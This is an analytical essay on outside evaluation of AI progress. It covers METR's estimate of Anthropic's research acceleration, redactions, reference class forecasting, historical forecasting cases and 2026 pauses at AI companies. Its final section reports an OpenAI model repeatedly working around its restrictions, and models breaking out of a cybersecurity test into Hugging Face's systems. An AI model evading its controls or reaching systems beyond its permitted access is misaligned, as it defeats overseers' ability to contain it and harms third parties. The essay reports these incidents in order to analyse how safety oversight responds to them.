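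METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but two Anthropic researchers helped throughout. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration, and they spent a lot of time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on the work. Their help probably kept the evaluators from misreading some of the records, but it may also have led them to adopt some of the company's assumptions.

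### From test scores to "twice as fast"

METR's main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. Anthropic's version includes models it has never released. With a date and a score for each model, an evaluator can compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, an increase from 10 points a year to 19 would be an acceleration of 1.9 times.

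METR obtained this figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The unreleased models made a large difference because they make a lasting acceleration more plausible. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. A single jump would keep a company a fixed distance ahead of its old trend, perhaps six months, whereas a doubled pace would put it another year ahead every year.

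New data also explains most of the gap between METR's figure and the 1.7-times acceleration that Anthropic had reported shortly before in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Without data on those models, an outsider who reproduced Anthropic's calculation perfectly would still have got too low a number.

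The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty in each model's score but leaves out other sources of doubt, such as the choice of models. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean that the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other companies would be unfair to Anthropic and METR could still prefer the higher figure.

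METR's evaluators judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They did not all agree, and a true multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR said the estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

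The test scores alone would not justify much confidence in a doubling, because defensible methods give estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish, and the estimate of a doubling is a judgement based on all the evidence together.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

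The interviews show why this is hard to settle. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI the staff now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Both can be right, because more researchers and faster experiments both contribute, and the company didn't hold one constant while it changed the other. METR treated the staff polls, in which people claimed to work about 12 times as fast, as very weak evidence.

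Estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused adds uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. With the same 80% share, that figure falls to 1.24 if the true acceleration is 1.3 times and rises to 2.6 if it is 3 times. This range assumes that the 80% is exactly right, which METR doesn't claim.

A leader may not need to know exactly how much of the speedup came from AI to plan her safeguards. If the next dangerous ability will arrive in six months rather than twelve, her staff must do the same work before then, whether AI or new employees caused the speedup. The cause matters more after that, because hiring can't double the pace every year for long, whereas AI that helps build better AI might keep accelerating the work.

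METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. That is a good reason to doubt outsiders without such detail, including those who are sure a bottleneck will appear.

### Two versions of the August estimate

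In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

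Anthropic could defend "not yet by a factor of 2" as its honest best guess if its staff thought that their central estimate was probably too high. But a reader couldn't have told whether the phrase meant 1.2 or 1.97, and most would not have guessed 1.97. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 was also unclear, because it gave only a lower bound of "at least" 1.5 times, which is also true of 1.97. Someone who had read both documents knew only that the figure was probably between 1.5 and 2.

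When a policy sets a threshold, staff will naturally report which side of it their estimate falls on. A chief executive should also ask for the central estimate and the range. If the threshold is two, an estimate of 1.97 calls for quite different preparations from an estimate of 1.2, even though both are below it.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's threshold of a doubled pace. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present herself as one of the investigators, thought the company seemed to have crossed it, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

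A central estimate of two is not conclusive, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared current progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI.

These two differences have opposite effects on the estimate. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above the average that METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 times would be only about 1.6 times on the policy's baseline. If AI tools were also already making research 10% faster during that earlier period, removing their help would lower the baseline and bring the figure back up to about 1.7. With slightly different assumptions, the same data would put Anthropic above two.

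If the best estimate is at the threshold, the chance that the company has crossed it is about even, so a company that acts only when its staff conclude that it has crossed will be late about half the time. If acting too late would do more harm than acting too early, the staff should recommend action while they still think the company is probably below the threshold. METR's agreement that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe suggests that this action need not have been a pause. It could have been faster work on safeguards or a fuller public report.

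Anthropic did not dispute METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based partly on models still to come.

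McCandlish's agreement is only partly independent support for METR's estimate, because the evaluators had used his company's data and talked to his researchers. It does show that the estimate wasn't based on a misunderstanding that insiders could easily point out.

### What outsiders had expected

In this case, the outsiders moved toward a more alarming estimate because of evidence from inside the company. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

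Zvi found it strange that METR's report surprised so many people, since employees with inside information had been saying publicly that progress was very fast. In his view, anyone who had to change their mind a lot after the report had made a mistake earlier. Outsiders had some reason to discount these statements, because the employees also had a product and shares to sell, but it now looks as if they discounted them too much.

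But outsiders would have been wrong to believe everything insiders said. Anthropic's considered estimate in August was a speedup of just under two times, close to what METR found, while its staff told pollsters they were working many times faster. The lesson for outsiders is to give more weight to a company's careful private estimate than to its employees' impressions, although the impressions are usually what they hear.

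Readers can also roughly gauge the strength of the hidden evidence from how much METR changed its mind. For example, if its evaluators went from a 10% chance that progress had doubled to a 50% chance, their odds rose from 1:9 to 1:1, so the evidence must have been about nine times as likely to appear if progress had doubled as if it had not. A reader who trusts METR could multiply her own starting odds by nine, which would raise a 5% probability to about 32%. METR has not published probabilities like these, so readers can do this calculation only roughly.

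Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave about a 9% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave about 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

One surprise doesn't prove that either group was badly calibrated, because events with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven. It does favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about four. But it is weak evidence against the superforecasters' much lower estimates of existential risk, since a person can misjudge how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that the risk is low.

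Outside experts, who underestimated how well models would score on hard tests, have also overestimated how much models would help with ordinary work. The economists and machine learning experts in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save programmers almost 40% of their time, but the programmers took longer with it. A chief executive who raises every outside estimate because outsiders underestimated progress last time could therefore make some of those estimates less accurate.

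### Evidence that only the reviewer can see

The report METR submitted was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

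The terms of the two autumn reviews differed in ways that affect how much weight they deserve:

| | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could block publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
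| What Anthropic did | Redacted nothing | Redacted most of the best evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the misalignment review, but that is weak evidence that the review was freer, because a company has little need to redact a review of its own written argument, which contains few secrets it hasn't already decided how to handle. The right to block publication could also distort the public record without leaving a trace. If a company blocked one critical review in four, people would see the other three and conclude that reviewers were less critical than they were. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback changed none of their conclusions, and nothing suggests that the company has ever blocked a review by METR. Readers have to take the reviewers' word about the feedback and have no way to check whether a review was blocked.

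McCandlish argued that the redacted details would help other developers go faster, and he also called them commercially sensitive. The first argument is good for details about methods, but weaker for details about how fast the company is moving, such as a growth rate, which would alarm rivals more than help them. Only people who have seen the unredacted report can tell how much of each kind Anthropic removed.

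Someone other than METR could read the full report without making it public. Zvi endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then check whether the redactions hid methods or just bad news. But they might leak the methods, and few could judge the technical evidence without expert help. A small government body with specialists who have security clearances would probably be a better reviewer.

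### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with close to an employee's access. McCandlish said that METR's acceleration assessment was separate from this commitment and had begun well before it, but showed why such evaluators were a good idea. The reviewers of the misalignment section had also started under older terms, and said they lacked the level of access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators.

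Unlike METR, an evaluator who stays could try an unreleased model herself, see estimates before staff had polished them, and notice when a test she had watched in March was missing from a report in June. She could also raise a problem while the company was still deciding. METR finished its review of the August risk report in November, after Anthropic had trained newer models.

Payment can cast doubt on an outside evaluator's independence, but so can access to a company's models. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. An evaluator who would lose that access by writing a harsh report has a reason to soften it.

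A company can dismiss its own safety staff, as OpenAI did with three researchers according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, but it can't dismiss an evaluator whom somebody else employs. It can still decline to renew her access, and it may not have to give a reason unless the agreement requires one. A fixed term that the company can't end early would protect her better than a promise of editorial freedom. She would also need the right to tell the public if the company cut off her access or blocked a finding.

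The hardest problem is that, even if she were completely secure, an evaluator who spent a year with the staff might come to make the same mistakes. She would watch the same demonstrations, run the same tests and have lunch with the people she was assessing. In the earlier example, ten staff reports whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 were worth about 1.56 independent reports. Adding an equally accurate evaluator whose errors were independent of theirs would raise this to 2.56. If her errors became as closely correlated with the staff's as theirs were with each other, adding her would raise it only to 1.57.

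She could still be useful, because her better information would make her own errors smaller than those of an outsider who had seen only published documents. The company could keep the review more independent by replacing her every year or so, though it would lose what she had learned. A less disruptive precaution is for her to write down her own estimate, with her reasons, before she sees the staff's figure. The chief executive would then have two separate estimates and could ask both sides to explain the difference.

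## Past projects and AI programs that were judged from outside

It may take years to learn whether Anthropic or METR judged the pace of research better in 2026, but researchers can already check promoters' forecasts for older projects that have finished. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. It compares the forecasts officials had when they decided to build with the final cost and the first-year benefits, such as the number of passengers.

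| Type of project | Average cost against forecast | Average benefits against forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 40% higher | 34% lower |
| Tunnels | 36% higher | 19% lower |
| Power plants | 36% higher | 6% lower |
| Bridges | 32% higher | 4% lower |
| Roads | 24% higher | 4% lower |

Suppose a railway and a road are each forecast to bring £2 of benefits for every £1 of cost. If each forecast is wrong by the average amount for its type of project, the railway brings £1.32 of benefits for £1.40 of cost and isn't worth building. The road brings £1.92 for £1.24 and still is. A leader needs to know how large an error would change her decision, as well as how large the error usually is. The true errors may be larger, because figures for badly run projects often aren't released.

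Computer projects are closer to AI. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its managers had forecast, and overruns were about as common as savings. But the average project cost 1.8 times its forecast, because a few went far over. One with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. On the curve that best fits the data, of the projects that cost more than double their forecast, about 41% cost more than four times the forecast and about 12% cost more than ten times.

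Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this happens because the parts of a computer system depend on each other, so a fault in one forces changes in many others. They tested the idea only in a simulation, and their data leave out cancelled projects, which were probably worse. If their explanation also holds for AI, a chief executive can't take much comfort from staff whose last few budgets were accurate, because those staff may not have had a bad project yet.

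### Honest optimism or deliberate misstatement

People who forecast too low a cost may believe their forecast, or they may know it is wrong and want the project approved. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, thinks deliberate misstatement is the main cause in big public works. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that nine in ten of 258 transport projects went over budget, and that forecasts didn't improve in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that professionals making honest mistakes would have learned from them. British planners told interviewers that they often knew the real cost but found it hard to pass on, because a high figure reduced the chance of national funding. Martin Wachs found much the same among transit planners in the United States.

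The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The students who recalled their past assignments stayed just as optimistic, although they had no funding to win. A city that builds one metro also gets little practice at forecasting metros. And if a government picks the cheapest-looking of ten honest proposals, the optimizer's curse will make the winner run over budget, however experienced the forecasters are. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that such selection may affect their data. The interviews are better evidence, but they show only that some planners misstate costs, not how many.

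Other researchers reject the whole account. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wrote, in a paper quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main causes of cost rises. Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018), criticising studies that mix starting points or drop extreme cases. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) say that the data behind the account rest on flawed methods.

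The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate the result is compared with. Suppose planners estimate a bridge's cost at £100 million when they first propose it, £150 million when the government approves it and £165 million when the builders sign the contract. If the bridge ends up costing £180 million, the overrun is 80%, 20% or 9%. An AI company can make its record look better in the same way, by comparing a release date with the latest plan instead of the one its leaders approved.

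*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that honest optimism dominates in small projects and deliberate misstatement in big ones, where political pressure is higher. This is plausible, but it isn't a measured result. If it is right, a chief executive should worry more about deliberate misstatement in the plan for a flagship model than in one for a minor tool.

### Correcting an estimate with past results

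Leaders can correct for optimism without settling where it comes from. Reference class forecasting does this by replacing part of the staff's judgement with the record of similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw the need for it while working on a school curriculum in Israel. Team members expected to need 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought that this team was slightly worse than average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. The expert was on the team and already knew how similar projects had gone, but he didn't use that knowledge to forecast until somebody asked.

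The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new one. For British road schemes, Flyvbjerg and the consultants Cowi used 172 completed roads.
2. Work out how far those projects went over budget. Half of the roads went over by no more than 15%, and 80% of them by no more than 32%.
3. Decide what risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate to match. A road with an estimate of £100 million gets a budget of £115 million if the funder accepts a 50% risk, and £132 million if it accepts only 20%.

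The lower budget suits a funder with many projects, and the higher one suits a funder with a single project and no spare money.

The first practical use was in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters of a tram line put its cost at about £320 million, including a reserve. The consultants Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the 57% increase for rail to the basic cost of £255 million and got £400 million, which was supposed to leave a 20% risk of an overrun. Arup warned that this figure was probably too low because the plan was at such an early stage. Edinburgh opened its trams in 2014, three years late and on a changed route, for about £628 million in 2004 prices. Arup's estimate was closer than the promoters' but still covered less than two-thirds of the final cost.

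Flyvbjerg adds that the method helps mainly when forecasters want to be accurate. Forecasters who misstate costs on purpose will resist it, and leaders will also need independent reviews and penalties. Managers may also spend a larger reserve because they have it.

### Choosing a class for an AI program

If the chief executive's staff estimate that safeguards for the next model will cost $100 million, the right budget depends on which past projects she compares the safeguards with. The table takes its increases for transport projects from Flyvbjerg, for nuclear projects from *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), and for dams from *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019).

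| Class of past projects | Budget with a 50% risk of overrun | Budget with a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | $115 million | $132 million |
| Rail | $140 million | $157 million |
| Hydroelectric dams | About $140 million | $204 million |
| Nuclear projects | $167 million | $302 million |

At a 20% risk, her budget more than doubles if she chooses nuclear projects instead of roads. Staff who want approval can therefore pick a class that favours their project, which makes an optimistic estimate look objective. None of these classes is much like an AI program. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says that the method doesn't apply to power plants with radically different designs, and the same is probably true of a model that a company trains in a new way. Flyvbjerg answers that optimism is worst in projects an organisation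 has never tried before, so the outside view is most useful there, even though a good class is hard to find when the technology is new.

The best reference class is probably the company's own earlier work. If its last six sets of safeguards took 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 3 times as long as planned, a leader should expect the next set to take about 1.4 times as long as planned, and allow for nearly twice as long if a delay would be serious. She can learn almost nothing from six cases about the chance of a delay worse than any of them.

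She should apply this correction only to work she needs finished. If her staff expect a dangerous capability in 12 months and she adds 40%, she will plan for it in about 17 months and may have the safeguards ready too late. The forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics expected it to take longer than it did, which is the opposite of the mistake builders make when they finish late.

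### The argument that optimism helps

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that it can be good to underestimate how hard a project will be, because people also underestimate their ability to solve problems. He thought that people would never start if they saw the difficulties in advance, but that once committed they find solutions, and the project turns out as well as they had hoped or better. He called this the hiding hand, because something seems to hide the difficulties from people for their own good.

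Hirschman's evidence was eleven development projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested his idea on the 327 projects for which they had data on both costs and benefits. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by more than costs exceed theirs. This happened in 22% of the projects. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45% above the forecast and benefits were 90% above it. On average, though, costs were 53% above the forecast and benefits were 11% below it.

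The test counts strongly against Hirschman's claim that the pattern is typical, but it doesn't show that most of these projects were mistakes. Suppose officials expect a dam to cost £100 million and bring £300 million of benefits, and it actually costs £150 million and brings £270 million. The dam fails the test but was still well worth building. If a correct cost forecast would have stopped the officials from building it, their optimism did some good.

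Lavagnon Ika, who defends Hirschman, got the opposite result when he asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory. He found the hiding hand four times as common as its opposite. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) objects that people remember their projects as better than they were, and that Ika counted four of the seven points on his scale as success. Supervisors who answered at random would have reported success 57% of the time. The objection is fair, and records of actual costs deserve more trust than the memories of people who ran the projects.

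Even where Hirschman is right, a project has to survive an unexpected problem long enough for people to solve it. Engineers who hit unexpected rock can redesign a tunnel while the money lasts. But if an AI company's staff underestimate how dangerous a model is, the model may do harm before anyone can find a solution. His argument therefore gives some reason for optimism when presenting a project to a funder, but only a weak one when presenting it to a safety board.

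### Space Shuttle Challenger

Unlike the statistics, individual cases can show who knew what when leaders decided to go ahead. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

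A safety officer at the launch range had studied the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which amounts to reference class forecasting. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring it just below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that those rockets had carried no crew, so the shuttle had to be far safer. But they had no record of their own that could support a figure a thousand times lower.

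The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying because the rubber seals in the boosters might not work in the cold. NASA staff challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Senior officials approved the launch without hearing about the engineers' advice, and a seal failed.

Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it may have reassured the managers, but even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. Feynman compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68, which was roughly what the engineers had estimated.

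NASA's leaders could have gotten a good estimate from the program's own engineers, without asking outsiders. The same was true in the earlier example, in which four managers each softened their engineers' figure.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert of Georgetown predicted that machines might translate usefully in several important fields within five years, perhaps three.

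By 1966 the American government had spent around $20 million on machine translation. The agencies funding it had asked a committee known as ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to review the work. The committee was outside the programs, but some of its members had worked on machine translation themselves. It reported that year that human translators were faster, more accurate and cost about half as much, that the government had no shortage of them, and that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended funding language research and tools to help human translators.

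The agencies paid more attention to the discouraging half of the advice, and American funding for machine translation almost disappeared for about a decade. ALPAC was right about the machines of 1966, and Dostert had been badly wrong. But by 1970 the US Air Force was using a system called Systran for rough translations from Russian, and by the late 1970s a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts into French. These systems were useful because the readers accepted rough text or the subject was very narrow. The committee had judged the machines mainly as replacements for human translators, so it gave little weight to uses where poor translations would do.

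### The Lighthill report on British AI

In the early 1970s, some AI researchers expected machines to have knowledge as broad as a person's in the 1980s and to be more intelligent than people by 2000. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, whether it should fund such work.

Lighthill's report, which the council published in 1973, divided the field into three parts. He approved of automating particular industrial tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, especially work on general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was that methods that worked on small test problems failed on real ones because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets bigger. A program that considers 10 options at each step has to search 1,000 sequences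 for three steps but 10 billion for ten.

The council published replies alongside the report. Donald Michie, who led work on robots at Edinburgh, defended that work, and Stuart Sutherland argued that the part Lighthill wanted to drop was a subject in its own right. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued similarly in a review that intelligence could be studied as a set of problems and methods, whether or not the results helped industry or explained the brain. He also objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was an attempt to get around it.

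Lighthill's critics had a good point about the subject, but it didn't show that they could solve the problem soon. British funding shrank, and research continued at only a few universities until the government began a large computing program in 1983. The machines the optimists had predicted did not arrive in the 1980s. The AI products that sold in that decade were mostly narrow systems built around expert knowledge of one task, much as Lighthill would have expected. He also expected the field to split up over the following 25 years and its attempt at general intelligence to fade away, but fifty years after his report, hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose language models.

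### A speech program that met its target

A program can also lose its funding after meeting its goals. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, published a letter dismissing most research on speech recognition. He argued that a machine couldn't recognise ordinary speech without something like a native speaker's knowledge of the language. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, nevertheless began a five-year program in 1971 that cost about $15 million. A group of researchers led by Allen Newell had set the target, which was to build a system by 1976 that could understand connected speech from several speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of sentences.

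Three of the four main systems fell short of the target. The fourth, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, handled 1,011 words from five speakers and misunderstood about 5% of their sentences. But it accepted only sentences that followed a fixed grammar, so on average only about 33 of the 1,011 words could come next at any point. Although the target allowed this, people could not talk to Harpy freely, and DARPA declined to pay for the next stage.

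Both positions were defensible, because the researchers had met the written terms and the agency had learned that the terms described something it didn't want. Pierce had been right about ordinary speech in the 1970s, but he had underestimated what researchers would gain from trying. DARPA returned to speech research in the 1980s, and later recognisers used one of Harpy's main ideas, which was to follow only the most promising interpretations of a sentence.

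An AI company runs the same risk when it promises to continue if a model passes a test, or to pause if the model fails. Before the work starts, the chief executive could reduce this risk by asking the people who will rely on the result to describe how a system might meet the target and still disappoint them.

### Watson at MD Anderson

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with IBM on a system to advise doctors on treatment. The system would use IBM's Watson program, which had beaten champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. In 2013 the hospital announced that Watson would help its mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia.

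MD Anderson's first contract with IBM was worth $2.4 million. The hospital extended it repeatedly until the fees reached about $39 million, and payments to other suppliers brought the project's total cost to about $62 million. IBM stopped supporting the software in September 2016, and doctors never used it to treat patients outside of tests. The hospital had meanwhile moved to a new medical records system that the software couldn't read.

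University of Texas auditors reported only after all this, in November 2016. They found that the hospital had bypassed normal purchasing procedures and had agreed to some fees just below the level that required approval from the university's board. They said they were not judging the science or what the system could do. IBM maintained that the project had succeeded and that the hospital could have put the system to use.

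The audit is good evidence about how the hospital made its decisions, but it can't prove that Watson didn't work, although people often cite it for that. Each extension was a fairly small request, and nobody outside the project had to approve the total. This is a reason for an AI company to base review thresholds on the running total of money or computing power, so that staff can't avoid review by dividing the work. A company that wants an outside estimate of capability also has to ask for one, because auditors who check contracts won't provide it.

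### Whether the outsiders were right

These cases give leaders more reason to believe outsiders about existing systems than about future ones. ALPAC and Lighthill judged the systems of their time well, and better than the optimists inside the field, but their forecasts were less reliable. ALPAC's doubts about useful translation were proved wrong within a few years for narrow uses, while Lighthill's doubts about general intelligence held up for decades. The optimists correctly predicted that machines would one day translate well, but expected it at least forty years too early.

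Measuring a current system by testing it takes different skills from forecasting the next ten years of research, which depend on methods that nobody has invented yet. A chief executive should therefore give outside evaluators more weight on what her model can do today than on where the research is heading, unless they have a record of good forecasts. A correct judgement of the present may be enough for a funder to justify stopping, but it isn't enough for a safety board, because a model's harmlessness today is little evidence about its successor.

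Later success also doesn't prove that the cuts were wrong, because nobody can observe what the researchers would have done with the money. Modern translation relies on computing power and collections of digital text that didn't exist in 1966, so another decade of funding might have achieved little. But the cuts delayed progress, which makes the pessimists' forecasts look better than they were.

A larger problem is that people investigate failures more often than successes. Suppose insiders are confident about 100 programs, of which 80 succeed and 20 fail. Outsiders warn against 15 of the failures and 25 of the successes. Anyone who studies only the failures will find that the outsiders were right 75% of the time and the insiders were never right. Over all 100 programs, the insiders were right 80 times and the outsiders 70 times.

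Commissions of inquiry rarely examine programs that went well. The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule and below its planned cost, and few people cite its managers' forecasts as a lesson. Flyvbjerg's data are better because they include projects that went well, though they leave out projects that governments rejected or abandoned. A chief executive can avoid this bias toward failures in her own company by recording every outside warning when it arrives, along with her staff's answer, and later checking the warnings about programs that turned out fine as carefully as the rest.

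## Decisions to pause, continue or shelve models in 2026

ALPAC and Lighthill advised funders about other people's work. In 2026, AI companies stopped or held back their own work several times, partly because of what their staff had found. OpenAI made most of the decisions that became public.

Outsiders have seen almost nothing of the deliberations behind these decisions. They have only the companies' later announcements, which the companies had good reason to word so that the decisions sounded careful, and the accounts of a few people who resigned or lost their jobs. Outsiders can therefore establish what a company stopped, and for how long, much more easily than why it stopped.

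### An experimental model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped its employees from using an experimental model designed to work alone for long periods. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, the model had repeatedly tried to get around the restrictions on it. The model had also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and an OpenAI employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* said that taking it down had held back the company's own progress.

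OpenAI's tests had not prepared it for this behaviour. IT Brief UK quotes the company as saying that pre-deployment tests remain essential but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss". OpenAI added controls and then resumed limited internal use. When it published its account, several weeks had passed without a serious breach of the safeguards.

thezvi gives OpenAI credit for stopping and for describing the problem candidly, but objects that monitoring doesn't remove a model's tendency to work around its limits. If OpenAI uses each failure to find the underlying cause, its approach can work. If it only blocks the route that the model took, a more capable model will look for another. On this view, OpenAI ended the pause when it could catch the behaviour, without having fixed it.

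### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

Also in July, several OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with reduced safeguards. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Because an incident had already happened, its leaders didn't need to estimate how likely one was before making this decision. The company then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

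A second worry came from tests of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released and which had played no part in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model, so its leaders seem to have acted before they had an outside estimate.

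Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. The wording of the estimate made it easier to act early. If staff had thought there was a 30% chance that Astra was Critical, a rule to stop unless they could exclude that possibility would have paused the work, while a rule to stop only once they concluded that it was Critical would have let the work continue.

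On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and tested the safeguards. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons.

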